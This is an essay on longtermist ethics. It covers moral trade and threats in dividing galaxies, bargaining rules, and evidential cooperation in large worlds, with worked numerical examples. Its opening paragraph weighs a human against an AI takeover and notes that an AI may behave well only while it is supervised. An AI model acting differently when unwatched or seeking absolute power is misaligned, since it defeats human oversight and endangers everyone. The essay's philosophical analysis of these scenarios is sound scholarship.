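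A human dictator would at least have a human mind, and might become kinder with time and safety. He might also be a sadist or a fanatic, and his AI might help him stay one. An AI that behaved well under supervision may have done so because it was supervised, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would use absolute power. Davidson's argument is most useful as a warning to people who would support a human takeover to prevent an AI one, but it gives no good reason to welcome either.

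### Promoting values now

If so much depends on what future rulers care about, people could try to influence this in advance. Anthis favours *moral circle expansion*, the effort to get people to care about more kinds of beings, such as farmed animals and digital minds. If powerful AI locks in somebody's values this century, concern that spreads before then could affect how trillions of beings are treated. Brauner and Grosse-Holz want some people to do this work, but think preventing extinction is generally more urgent and more reliable, because ideas promoted today may not survive for millions of years.

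Whether campaigns to spread values have lasting effects depends partly on how people later reflect on those values. If people eventually reflect well and reach the same conclusions wherever they start, early campaigns will make little difference, except to those who suffer in the meantime. If the conclusions depend on the starting point, campaigns could matter enormously. But campaigners would then be choosing between several possible answers on other people's behalf, rather than helping them find the one they would have reached anyway. Their opponents could also try to make that choice for people.

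Such contests can be very wasteful. If two groups of equal skill each spend a million pounds pulling the public in opposite directions, opinion may stay where it was, and the groups will have two million pounds less for things they both want. Christiano has recommended sympathy for the values future people would hold after reflection, partly to encourage cooperation in place of these contests and partly because we may be too confident in our own peculiar judgements. Someone who agrees would put more effort into creating good conditions for argument and less into winning converts.

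Widening moral concern involves less conflict than most campaigns do, because most people who resist it don't want the suffering itself, as Althaus argued about meat eaters. But campaigners can still do harm by being vague. People who learn to love animals without thinking about how most wild animals live may want to take wildlife to other planets, as DiGiovanni fears. If people care deeply about digital minds, extortionists can also threaten those minds to get what they want. Promoting narrower concerns, such as not creating beings that suffer severely and not giving in to threats against them, would be safer than promoting general enthusiasm for life.

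Leaving everything to argument also has a drawback, because the beings with most at stake can't take part. People who already benefit from animals or digital workers have a strong incentive to accept arguments for ignoring those beings. Campaigners can speak for them without manipulating anyone, by showing how they live, publishing the evidence on what they feel, and answering the strongest objections. Campaigners could also press for a law against inflicting extreme suffering, like the one Althaus and his co-authors suggest, without waiting for agreement on wider rights.

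## Reaching a compromise among people whose reflected values differ

People who still disagree after long and careful reflection will have to share the universe or fight over it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a divided humanity could still reach a mostly great future, one worth at least half as much as the best feasible future. They assume that only a narrow range of futures qualifies, as fussy moral views imply. But people can sometimes hit a narrow target by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for designs that work. The chance of a mostly great future therefore depends heavily on how many people will aim for a good future and what they can get everyone else to agree to.

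### Whether most people would aim at the good

The most hopeful possibility is *WAM-convergence* (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence), in which, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. Accuracy and motivation are both required because people could all agree on a mistake, or know what was best and ignore it. A subjectivist can take "accurate" to mean matching what they themselves would value after reflection.

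WAM-convergence also requires people to have what philosophers call a *de dicto* desire to do good, meaning a desire to do whatever turns out to be good. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks it is the best thing to do. If she would switch on learning that something else was better, her desire is *de dicto*. If she would carry on anyway, it is *de re*, because she is attached to this particular good thing. People with only *de re* motives would ignore reflection if it pointed away from their favourite cause.

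If WAM-convergence were likely, even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because he too would work out what was good and come to want it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but this agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Some of the agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

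Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may diverge much more as they continue. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not after 100 miles. If reflection changed opinions at random, the expected distance between two people would grow with the square root of the amount of reflection, so 100 times as much would put them ten times as far apart. This model assumes that good arguments don't lead everyone towards the same views, which a moral realist would dispute.

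Past moral progress doesn't guarantee future progress. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear once AI does all the work. Many groups won their rights by protesting and striking, but chickens can't do this, and designers could make digital servants that never complain.

Wealth might make people more generous. Suppose the *x*th unit of money a woman spends on herself is worth 100/*x* to her, and every unit she spends on others is worth 1. She then spends her first 100 units on herself and gives away the rest, which is half of an income of 200 and 99.99 per cent of an income of a million. Real billionaires give away a smaller share. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they donate about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. The share is perhaps 20 to 50 per cent if one leaves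 out the income they reinvest. But some selfish desires have no limit. A man might want ever more copies of himself, or larger monuments than his rival's, however many galaxies he owned.

Altruists care about future people, so they might also save more than others and come to own most of the world's wealth. But people with misguided ideologies can be just as patient, and if somebody settles the important questions soon, nobody's savings will have time to grow.

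### The argument that they would not

Superintelligent AI could run billions of simulated reflections for each person and correct their factual mistakes, but people would still have to want to follow the results. They could choose AI advisers that never question their outlook, or hear the advice and ignore it. For example, you may buy your partner a birthday present even though you suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, you would give the money to strangers instead.

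Moorhouse and MacAskill argue mainly that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, they expect the correct moral view to strike most people as weird or even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act is wrong automatically motivates someone to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to learn the moral truth, just as some avoid lectures about charity. If it doesn't, they could all learn the truth and still act as before.

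If moral realism is false, Carlsmith's difficulty returns, because there is no moral truth for different people's reflections to converge on. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experience was best, out of countless possible experiences that include some no human has had. Forethought's essay compares this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

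The argument about needles is strong if both people hold fussy views, but someone with an easygoing view doesn't need others to choose the same future. The argument about realism depends more on guesswork, since nobody knows how strange the moral truth would seem. Even if knowing the moral truth moved each person only slightly, it might gradually change laws and schools, which would influence later generations much more.

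Some commenters expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get whatever those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this may be like a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmate will be best friends for ever, because both people could change beyond recognition. That is a good reply to anyone who expects to favour people like themselves, but a general wish to let others live as they choose could survive the change.

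Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence of reflected values is possible, because a small effort could then do far more good. A person who expects nobody else to share her reflected values might decide to seize as much power as she can. Suppose she has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she ruled alone. Multiplying her power by 100 would raise that to only a millionth. Suppose instead that humans, aliens and AIs would mostly converge, so that survival would bring 10 per cent of the achievable value. She could then do as much good by making survival 0.001 percentage points more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit in a footnote that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful, whose ambitions would matter most.

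### What a minority could achieve by trade

A good future may not require most people to aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider *partial AM-convergence*, in which only a minority reaches the right view and acts on it. This minority could be as small as one person in a million (about 8,000 people today) and would have to bargain with everyone else.

A compromise could use *moral trade*, in which people with different moral views make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering.

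The same method works for galaxies. Suppose group A values the near galaxies at 1 and the distant ones at 9, while group B values the near ones at 9 and the distant ones at 1. If they split both kinds evenly, each group gets half of 1 plus half of 9, which is 5. If A takes all the distant galaxies and B takes all the near ones, each gets 9 without having to persuade the other of anything.

In some real disagreements, each group may be able to get nearly everything it wants. For example, if most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other reachable galaxies. Groups could also trade because some want resources sooner, or are more willing to accept the risk that aliens have already settled a galaxy. Sometimes groups can share the same resources. People who value only bliss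 and people who value mainly wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Trade achieves much less if each group values every additional galaxy as much as the last and wants to fill it with something very specific. Similar values can even make a deal harder. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, but either could easily make a deal with environmentalists.

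If, on the right view, more galaxies are also always better, a lot depends on how many galaxies its supporters control before any trade. People who care about distant galaxies today are unusually likely to be altruists, but many others may come to want galaxies if they become very rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 100 is altruistic, about one in ten of the people who want as many galaxies as possible will be. They call this a rough guess and give no data for it.

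People can also trade to fund things that many of them care about slightly. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill discussed Tom Davidson's idea for funding "moral public goods" such as the end of poverty, which people want but not enough to pay for individually. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a pound spent on the poor at one penny. None of them would give a pound alone. But if each promises to give a pound provided all the others do, each spends £1 and gets a result they value at £10. The promises have to be binding, because each person would do best by letting the other 999 pay.

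### What could prevent these trades

Trade requires each side to have something the other wants. If A controlled every galaxy, B could only hope for A's generosity. Concentrating power also makes it less likely that anyone with the right values has a share of it. If one person in 1,000 would reach the right values, a group of ten people chosen at random has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, compared with more than 99 per cent for a group of 5,000.

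MacAskill told Wiblin that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral view even after reflection, and that absolute rulers are less likely to reflect well because they have no equals to challenge them. He thinks if a few countries have to build superintelligent AI together, a coalition of democracies would be much safer than one country, because even five members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. Such a coalition would still exclude most of the world from the bargaining.

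In the galaxy example, neither group minds what the other does with its share, but real groups may mind very much. If A abhors what B would build so strongly that this outweighs A's own 9, the trade leaves A worse off than if both kinds of galaxy stayed empty. A group that wants others to suffer causes this problem for nearly everybody, and fanatics may refuse to bargain at all.

Even willing traders may not trust each other. Suppose A hands over its half of the near galaxies, and B then keeps its half of the distant ones. A ends up with 4.5 instead of the 9 it expected, while B gets 9.5 instead of 9. A should still take the risk if it thinks B is more than about 11 per cent likely to keep its word, since the deal could give A 4 more than an even split and would leave it only 0.5 worse off if B cheats. A would need more confidence if cheating could leave it with nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill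 hope that superintelligent AI will make contracts unbreakable. This may be possible, but AIs that enforce a contract across galaxies for billions of years would have enormous power.

### How threats consume the gains

Suppose the trade has succeeded and each group has 9. B then threatens to fill a tenth of the near galaxies with something A abhors, which A counts as −6, unless A hands over half the distant ones. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, A has 9 − 6 = 3. If A gives in, it keeps 4.5, so it gives in, and ends up with less than the 5 it would have had from an even split with no trade. B gains only 0.5, because it hardly cares about distant galaxies. The combined value, which the trade had raised from 10 to 18, falls to 14.

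A might suspect a bluff, because B would lose 0.9 by carrying out the threat. B could respond by giving the job to a machine it can't recall. A could commit itself just as firmly to never giving in, which would remove B's reason to threaten, but only if B found out in time. If both had already committed themselves, B's machine would build what A abhors. The technology that makes contracts reliable could therefore also make blackmail threats credible.

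Small risks matter if the threat is bad enough. If A counted the outcome as −80, a 5 per cent chance of it would cancel A's gain of 4 from the trade. For the universe as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future has 0.99 − 0.01 = 98 per cent of the value it would have without threats. If bad things count 100 times as much, its value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

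People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so blackmailers could take most of their resources without carrying out a threat. A law against threats would help, but it would have to distinguish them from ordinary bargaining. Someone who says he will torture animals unless you pay him is clearly making a threat. If he says he will stop protecting them unless you pay, the case is less clear, because he may never have owed them protection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would accept such a law, or that it would last.

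Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if people could prevent threats, trade would probably produce a mostly great future on any moral view that puts an upper limit on value. The future would fall short of that on views where value grows in proportion to resources. If people carry out even a small share of threats, a mostly great future is likely only on views that subtract bads from goods before applying the limit and don't give bads much more weight than goods. They admit that they haven't studied threats in depth, and that researchers publish little on the subject for fear of encouraging threats.

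One critic thought future people would differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse replied that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill consider them neither very unlikely nor unworthy of attention. That is fair for an essay, but a planner who relies on trade can't leave out negative futures, because the ability to create what others abhor gives people bargaining power.

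### Blending, dividing, voting and bargaining

People who accept that they disagree still have to choose how to combine their values. The table compares several methods in the galaxy example, where having everything would be worth 10 to either group.

| Method | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A has the majority and takes everything | 10 | 0 |
| Both groups build a poor blend everywhere | 2 | 2 |
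| They divide each kind of galaxy evenly | 5 | 5 |
| They divide the galaxies and trade | 9 | 9 |
| They build an excellent blend everywhere | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Some people who want the universe to hold as much flourishing as possible worry that planners who don't want to seem strange or uncooperative might choose a poor compromise. The resulting future could be too strange for people with ordinary tastes and still hold far less flourishing than was possible. These critics would rather let each group fully pursue its own ideal in its own share of the universe, with rules against extreme suffering.

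The worry is justified when a blend loses what each side cares about. A blend has to be worth more than half of each group's ideal to beat an even split, and more than nine tenths to beat the trade. A society that is both blissful and wise might achieve this, but a temple dedicated to two gods who each demand exclusive worship would probably satisfy neither group of believers. A blend may be the only option when groups have to share one thing, such as the rules that govern borders between their territories.

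MacAskill's recent work gives another reason to divide the universe among many ideals. He told Wiblin about a theory he calls the "saturation view", on which variety is valuable in itself and each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value. A divided universe would have some of the variety that a single blend lacks.

Voting is simple, but it lets a majority forbid things it hardly cares about. For example, most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly and which, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, may do little harm to society. People may also vote to show loyalty to their group. And voters need to know whether they are being asked what they want or what they think is right, because a procedure that satisfies people's wants as far as possible may choose differently from one that pools their best guesses about what is right. A subjectivist has reason to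 prefer satisfying wants, and a realist has reason to prefer pooling guesses.

Bargaining takes account of how much each side cares. A standard rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without one. Suppose A values the distant galaxies at 9 and the near ones at 1, while B values them the other way round. If each side would get half of everything without a deal, worth 5, the rule gives A the distant galaxies and B the near ones. Each side gains 4, so the product is 16. If A would instead keep nine tenths of everything without a deal, worth 9 to A, and B would get 1, the rule gives A all the distant galaxies and four ninths of the near ones, worth about 9.4, and leaves B with 5. Even a weak group can therefore gain a great deal if it wants something the strong group values little, though the outcome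 still favours the strong group.

A compromise may be easier to reach early. People today might give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for safety and comfort. Once they are rich enough to have both, they may want the galaxies too. As with CEV, they may also agree more readily on a procedure before they know whose values it will favour. But an early bargain could commit them to giving up things whose value they don't yet understand.

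A single person who is unsure which moral theory is right can use the same methods within her own plan. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill says he isn't a utilitarian because we should have some degree of belief in a variety of moral views and compromise between them. She could divide her resources among the theories, or imagine their representatives voting and trading in a parliament like Bostrom's. Imaginary representatives can't break their promises, but she has to decide how much power each one has. If some of the theories hold that certain outcomes are unimaginably bad, she also has to stop their representatives from using those outcomes to control her whole plan.

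### If nobody aims at the good

People might reach a mostly great future without trying to. Humanity has become much richer even though hardly anyone tried to enrich the whole world, because people who seek wealth for themselves often gain by trading with others. If what is good for each person also adds up to what is best overall, selfishness might produce a good future in the same way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a compromise could work if total wellbeing is all that matters and anyone who has the best experiences can tell directly how good they are. Selfish people would then seek out those same experiences. But the experiences may be open only to minds very different from ours, just as a bat couldn't know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. A selfish person has no reason to create such a mind if it wouldn't be his own. He also has no reason to create other people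 who would be happy, and he may have a reason to create servants who would be miserable.

Some goods might arise as by-products of other aims. Almost any ambitious project needs knowledge and engineering, and these may be valuable in themselves. But people who want something only as a means usually stop when they have enough of it. Someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible. So a future in which nobody aimed at the good could still contain much of value. But if the target is as narrow as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, such a future would come close to the best one only by an extraordinary coincidence.

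### MacAskill's changing estimate

MacAskill has twice changed his estimate of how much of the achievable value humanity should expect if it survives. According to the introduction to Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*, he put the share below 1 per cent in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He raised it to nearly 10 per cent after coming across some of the essay's arguments, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent, after analysing them in more depth.

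He doesn't say how much each argument contributed. He and Moorhouse think widespread convergence is unlikely and partial convergence with trade is more realistic, so the prospect of trade probably accounts for much of the increase. Threats and concentrated power are among their main reasons for not being more hopeful. The figures are personal judgements, not results from a model.

The revisions still make a large difference to priorities. Suppose, as MacAskill does in an illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If survival brings 1 per cent of the achievable value, removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2 per cent of that value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 0.8 × 0.99 = 79.2 per cent, or 396 times as much. The ratio falls to 76 if survival brings 5 per cent, and to 36 if it brings 10 per cent. These ratios do not include how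 hard either task would be, and MacAskill regards this omission as the strongest objection to giving better futures priority over survival.

Low confidence in convergence also weakens the case for Bostrom's principle that people who care equally about all times should focus solely on reducing existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the principle would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless. It also argues that we can't justify this assumption by supposing that almost any society that survives will converge on a near-best form.

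One critic of the series concludes that if neither convergence nor trade is likely to bring about a near-best future, people might do better to keep improving the society they have than to aim at a distant ideal. On MacAskill's figures, moving from 5 to 10 per cent of the achievable value would double the value of survival.

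## Taking account of the values of civilisations out of reach

Moral trade works only between people who can make each other offers. Most of the universe may be so far away that nothing from Earth will ever reach it, so a civilisation there could neither bargain with humans nor compete with them for galaxies. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld argued that humans should take the values of such civilisations into account anyway, and that doing so would further human values. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). Researchers now usually call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), because an agent's cooperation is supposed to be evidence that similar agents elsewhere cooperate too.

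The argument needs four premises:

- The universe is large enough to contain a vast number of civilisations, most of them for ever out of contact with one another.
- Some of their members reason about decisions much as we do but value different things.
- When agents reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about what the others choose.
- These agents care about what happens in places they can never reach.

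Imagine a woman who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any is left. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value these things. Far away, another woman cares mainly about art. Her world has plenty of it, but also a great deal of misery that she could easily relieve. If each serves the other's values, both get much more of what they want. But neither can see what the other does, so each has to consider whether her own choice is evidence of what the other will choose.

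### Choices as evidence

Oesterheld explains the reasoning with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Anyone who answers C adds $2 to each other person's winnings, and anyone who answers D adds $5 to their own. Whatever the others do, you end up richer by answering D. But if everybody reasons this way, each person gets $5, whereas if everybody answers C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38.

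Now suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you in exactly the same situation. They will answer as you do, so you will get either $38 or $5.

A *causal decision theorist* judges an act only by what it causes. Her answer has no effect on the other letters, so she would answer D even against her own copies. An *evidential decision theorist* judges an act by what she should expect to happen if she performs it. If she answers C, she should expect her copies to do the same, so she answers C. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason *superrationality*. The argument weakens gradually as the players become less alike, so a small difference between them doesn't defeat it.

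Critics say that such a player only changes her prediction of what the others will do, not what they do. Lukas Gloor replies in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, that the same is true of someone pressing a light switch. He argues that in a universe governed by laws, nothing happens that wasn't going to happen, and all anyone can do is choose the act that makes it reasonable to predict the best outcome. This won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who can say that the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed the switch, but that the other letters would have been the same whatever she wrote.

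### When a compromise pays

Suppose you and a distant agent each control one region. If you use your region only for your own values, it yields 10 for your values and 0 for the other agent's. If you compromise, it yields 7 for each. The other agent has the same choice. The table gives the total for your values from both regions.

| | The other agent compromises | The other agent serves only its own values |
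|---|---|---|
| You compromise | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| You serve only your own values | 10 + 7 = 17 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

If both compromise, each set of values gets 14 instead of 10. But compromising always loses you 3, and you gain 7 only if the other agent compromises. Let *p* be the probability that it compromises if you do, and *q* the probability that it compromises if you don't. You should then compromise if 7 + 7*p* is greater than 10 + 7*q*, which means *p* − *q* must be more than 3/7, or about 43 percentage points. If *p* is 80 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent, compromising gives your values 12.6 on average and refusing gives them 11.4. If the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, compromising gives them 11.2 and refusing gives them 12.8.

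Hardly any two people are alike enough to meet this condition, so Oesterheld applies the argument to a very large universe. He supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents might not be correlated with us at all. If our cooperation made each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we could still expect 10 million more cooperators. In the example, if 1,000 distant agents each became 0.1 percentage points more likely to compromise, your values would gain 1,000 × 0.001 × 7 = 7 on average, which is more than the 3 you give up.

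This calculation leaves out the distant agents who share your values. They probably reason like you too, so if you compromise, more of them will too, and your values lose another 3 for each one who does. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, includes them in a mathematical model of ECL. When there are many agents, what you do in your own region hardly affects the total, and the result depends almost entirely on how strongly your choice is evidence about everyone else's.

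Suppose a million agents share your values and a million have the other set. If your compromising raises the probability that each agent of the first kind compromises by 1 percentage point, your values lose 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 3 = 30,000. If it raises the probability for each agent of the second kind by 0.5 points, your values gain 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 7 = 35,000, so compromising is worthwhile. At 0.4 points they gain only 28,000, which is less than they lose. With equal numbers on both sides, compromising is worthwhile only if your choice is at least 3/7 as strong as evidence about agents with different values as it is about agents with your own.

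The objection that correlations with aliens must be tiny therefore fails in a large enough universe, because making every correlation ten times smaller would reduce the gains and the losses alike. A better objection is that people who share values may also think alike. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is a method for reaching goals and can be combined with almost any goal. He points out that Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but have very different values. Two people are a small sample, though, and nobody has measured the ratio that matters.

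If an infinite universe already contains infinite value, it isn't obvious that any act changes the total. Gloor answers that this is a problem for every ethical view that adds up value across the universe, so it is no special reason to reject ECL. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how to value acts in an infinite universe, and Treutlein simply assumes a finite number of agents.

### The causal theorist's objection

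Most of this is irrelevant to causal decision theorists, whose view still has supporters among philosophers. A common test of decision theories is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in the closed one, but people who take only the closed box tend to get the million. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of philosophers would take both boxes and about 20 per cent would take one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

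Causal theorists also argue that treating choices as evidence leads to foolish decisions. Suppose a gene makes people both want to chew gum and develop fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing lowers the risk in both groups, yet chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene. An evidential theorist would apparently refuse the gum to avoid bad news about her genes.

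Oesterheld answers that the gene presumably works by giving people a craving. Someone who decides after studying the figures learns little about her genes from her decision, because her reasoning already explains it. This answer is convincing, but it limits ECL. Oesterheld says that if you act for a certain reason, your act is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. Cooperating because of ECL is therefore evidence only about agents who have also thought of something like it.

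A causal theorist can accept part of the conclusion. If she knew that someone would copy her tonight and make the copies play Hofstadter's game tomorrow, she would commit today to answering C, because her commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. She can't use this method with distant civilisations, since their members aren't copies of her future self.

Treutlein also mentions that even a little confidence in evidential decision theory may be reason enough to take ECL into account. In the example with two million agents, an evidential theorist expects to gain about 5,000 by compromising, while a causal theorist expects only to lose 3. Someone who gives evidential theory a 1 per cent chance of being right could weigh 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 against about 3 and compromise. However, this assumes that stakes are comparable between the two theories. It also magnifies whatever evidential theory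 recommends, so at 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.5, the same reasoning would lead her not to compromise.

### Whose values to serve, and in what form

Oesterheld argues that helping distant agents means serving the values they would hold after reflection, as we would want them to do for us. If another civilisation built monuments to values that humans later rejected as mistakes, its effort would be wasted, and so would ours if we did the same for them. Reflected values therefore determine both what humans stand to gain from cooperation and what they should offer.

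This again raises the question of which idealisation to use. Oesterheld thinks we should idealise other agents' values in whatever way those agents would approve of, but admits that finding this out seems very difficult. He also warns against idealising people into agreement with oneself. He is tempted to think that environmentalists would support intervening in nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer. But if he reasons this way, he should expect environmentalists to do the same, and they might conclude that he would want wild nature spread to other planets if he spent more time admiring it.

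Oesterheld suggests two kinds of evidence about what aliens value. One is human values, especially those of people who accept superrational arguments. The other is the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution, which might favour some attitudes in any civilisation. Researchers could start with attitudes found on Earth and ask whether evolution would tend to produce them elsewhere or whether they are accidents of human history.

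The relevant values are those about how far-off societies should go, on both sides, because distant agents can't affect our families. These can differ from what people want closer to home. Someone may want cannabis to be legal and still be annoyed when his daughter smokes it. Oesterheld cites research by Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine life in 2050 after changes such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change. People reliably supported a change if they expected it to make future people more caring and moral. Expectations about crime, poverty or economic development mattered less consistently. If distant agents are similar, they might care about our descendants' characters as well as their happiness. But this extrapolates a long way from one species' questionnaire answers, and the participants may have valued kind citizens mainly because they make others happy.

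Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile suggests a stronger objection. If leaving out one element such as boredom can ruin a future for humans, a rough guess at alien values may be worth nothing to the aliens. Oesterheld replies that we don't need to satisfy one particular species. A slightly wrong guess will suit some other civilisation if the values of all civilisations cover a continuous range, but it will suit nobody if they form small clusters separated by empty space. He doesn't claim to know which is true. For now, this uncertainty favours helping in ways that many different agents would welcome over trying to build one alien species' utopia.

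Cooperation achieves nothing for some combinations of values. We can't help aliens who care only about their own species if that species can't exist here. If two rulers each have 100 tons of steel, and one wants only paperclips and the other only staples, they gain nothing by each making what the other wants. Cooperation is also unnecessary if every careful thinker ends up with the same values, as some moral realists expect. ECL is therefore most useful if reflection leads civilisations to values that differ but are predictable enough for others to promote.

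Oesterheld recommends promoting moral reflection and moral pluralism, and making sure our better-informed descendants take part in this kind of cooperation. Reflection makes people more likely to act on the values they would want others to serve. Pluralism keeps a society from neglecting everything outside its favourite cause, which helps when nobody knows exactly whose values they are trying to benefit. It also leaves room to serve alien values better once people know more about them.

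### Why everyone would use the same weights

Cooperating agents still need to decide how much each set of values counts. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise one *compromise utility function*, a weighted sum of everybody's scores for outcomes, with every agent using the same set of weights. If each agent favours its own values, they miss chances to do better.

We can check this with an example from Treutlein's paper. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so *x* units spent on them in one place are worth √(2*x*) to him. If both spend only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. The table compares this with two compromises.

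| | Alice spends on Bob's values | Bob spends on his own values | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Each favours their own values | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Both give Bob's score a weight of 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

In the middle row, Alice gives Bob's score a weight of 1 and Bob gives it a weight of 3. Bob then uses so much on himself that his last units achieve little, while Alice neglects ways to help him that would take few resources. Using the same weight gives Alice an extra unit without leaving Bob worse off. Treutlein proves more generally that if no agent can do better without another doing worse, all of them must be maximising the same weighted sum.

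The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. If both gave Bob's score a weight of 1, Alice would get 14 and Bob only 2, so he would do better on his own. Treating all scores equally doesn't solve this, because multiplying all of a person's scores by 100 leaves their preferences unchanged. Oesterheld shows that setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1 can be unfair, even though it looks neutral. Under this rule, a millionaire who cooperates with a beggar might give up half her resources and get almost nothing back, so she has no reason to join if she can see this in advance.

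Oesterheld would rather choose weights that give all participants equal expected gains, though he leaves open how to measure those gains. Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly with Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the gains. In the example, this gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. He considers it a plausible *focal point*, a solution that separate agents might each pick because it stands out. The critics are right that the weights involve a choice, but ECL can survive this if similar agents tend to make the same choice. The problem would be more serious if each civilisation favoured a different rule.

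### What the bargaining model proves and leaves open

Nobody bargains in ECL, but Treutlein thinks bargaining theory can still help predict which compromise similar agents would choose. His model uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, a set of beliefs about what everyone will do in which each agent's act has the best expected result once the agent treats it as evidence about what the others will do. Both players cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. Treutlein proves that any compromise that leaves everybody better off than if they all served only themselves can be one too, including the compromise Nash's rule selects.

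The proof shows that cooperation can be consistent with evidential reasoning, but not that real agents' choices are correlated in the way the equilibrium requires. Treutlein doesn't try to explain where such correlations come from. He also points out that an agent can't first work out what its choice implies about the others and then choose, because the others are trying to work out the same thing about it. Max Daniel, who read a draft of the paper, gave this as a reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans.

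In the model, the gains can also disappear quickly. One version has two sets of values and square-root returns to resources, so spending four times as much achieves twice as much. The table gives the results when agents on each side think similar agents mostly share their own values.

| Chance that a similar agent has the other values | Share of resources each side gives to the other's values | Gain from cooperating |
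|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As agents with the other values become less likely, each side gives them less and expects to meet fewer of them, so the gain falls roughly with the square of that probability. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied a similar model, called this a "double decrease". The gain falls more slowly if returns diminish faster, as when utility grows with the logarithm of resources.

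Agents could also break away in groups. If Alice, Bob and Carol share a compromise, Alice and Bob may do better with a separate arrangement. Treutlein finds that the compromise selected by Nash's rule is sometimes unstable in this way. He proves that some stable compromise always exists if each agent's contribution to a value adds to everyone else's, and if a group that leaves expects the remaining agents to choose, from the responses that are efficient for them, the one that is worst for the group. If the group instead expects the others simply to pursue their own values, there may be no stable compromise.

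The gains also depend on what would happen without ECL. The obvious baseline is that every agent serves only its own values, but one could also calculate the baseline from the threats each agent might make. Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't matter when nobody can deliver a threat, though he doesn't rule out that it could. If the baseline is based on threats, the compromise can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

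### Rules of thumb, unequal positions and AI

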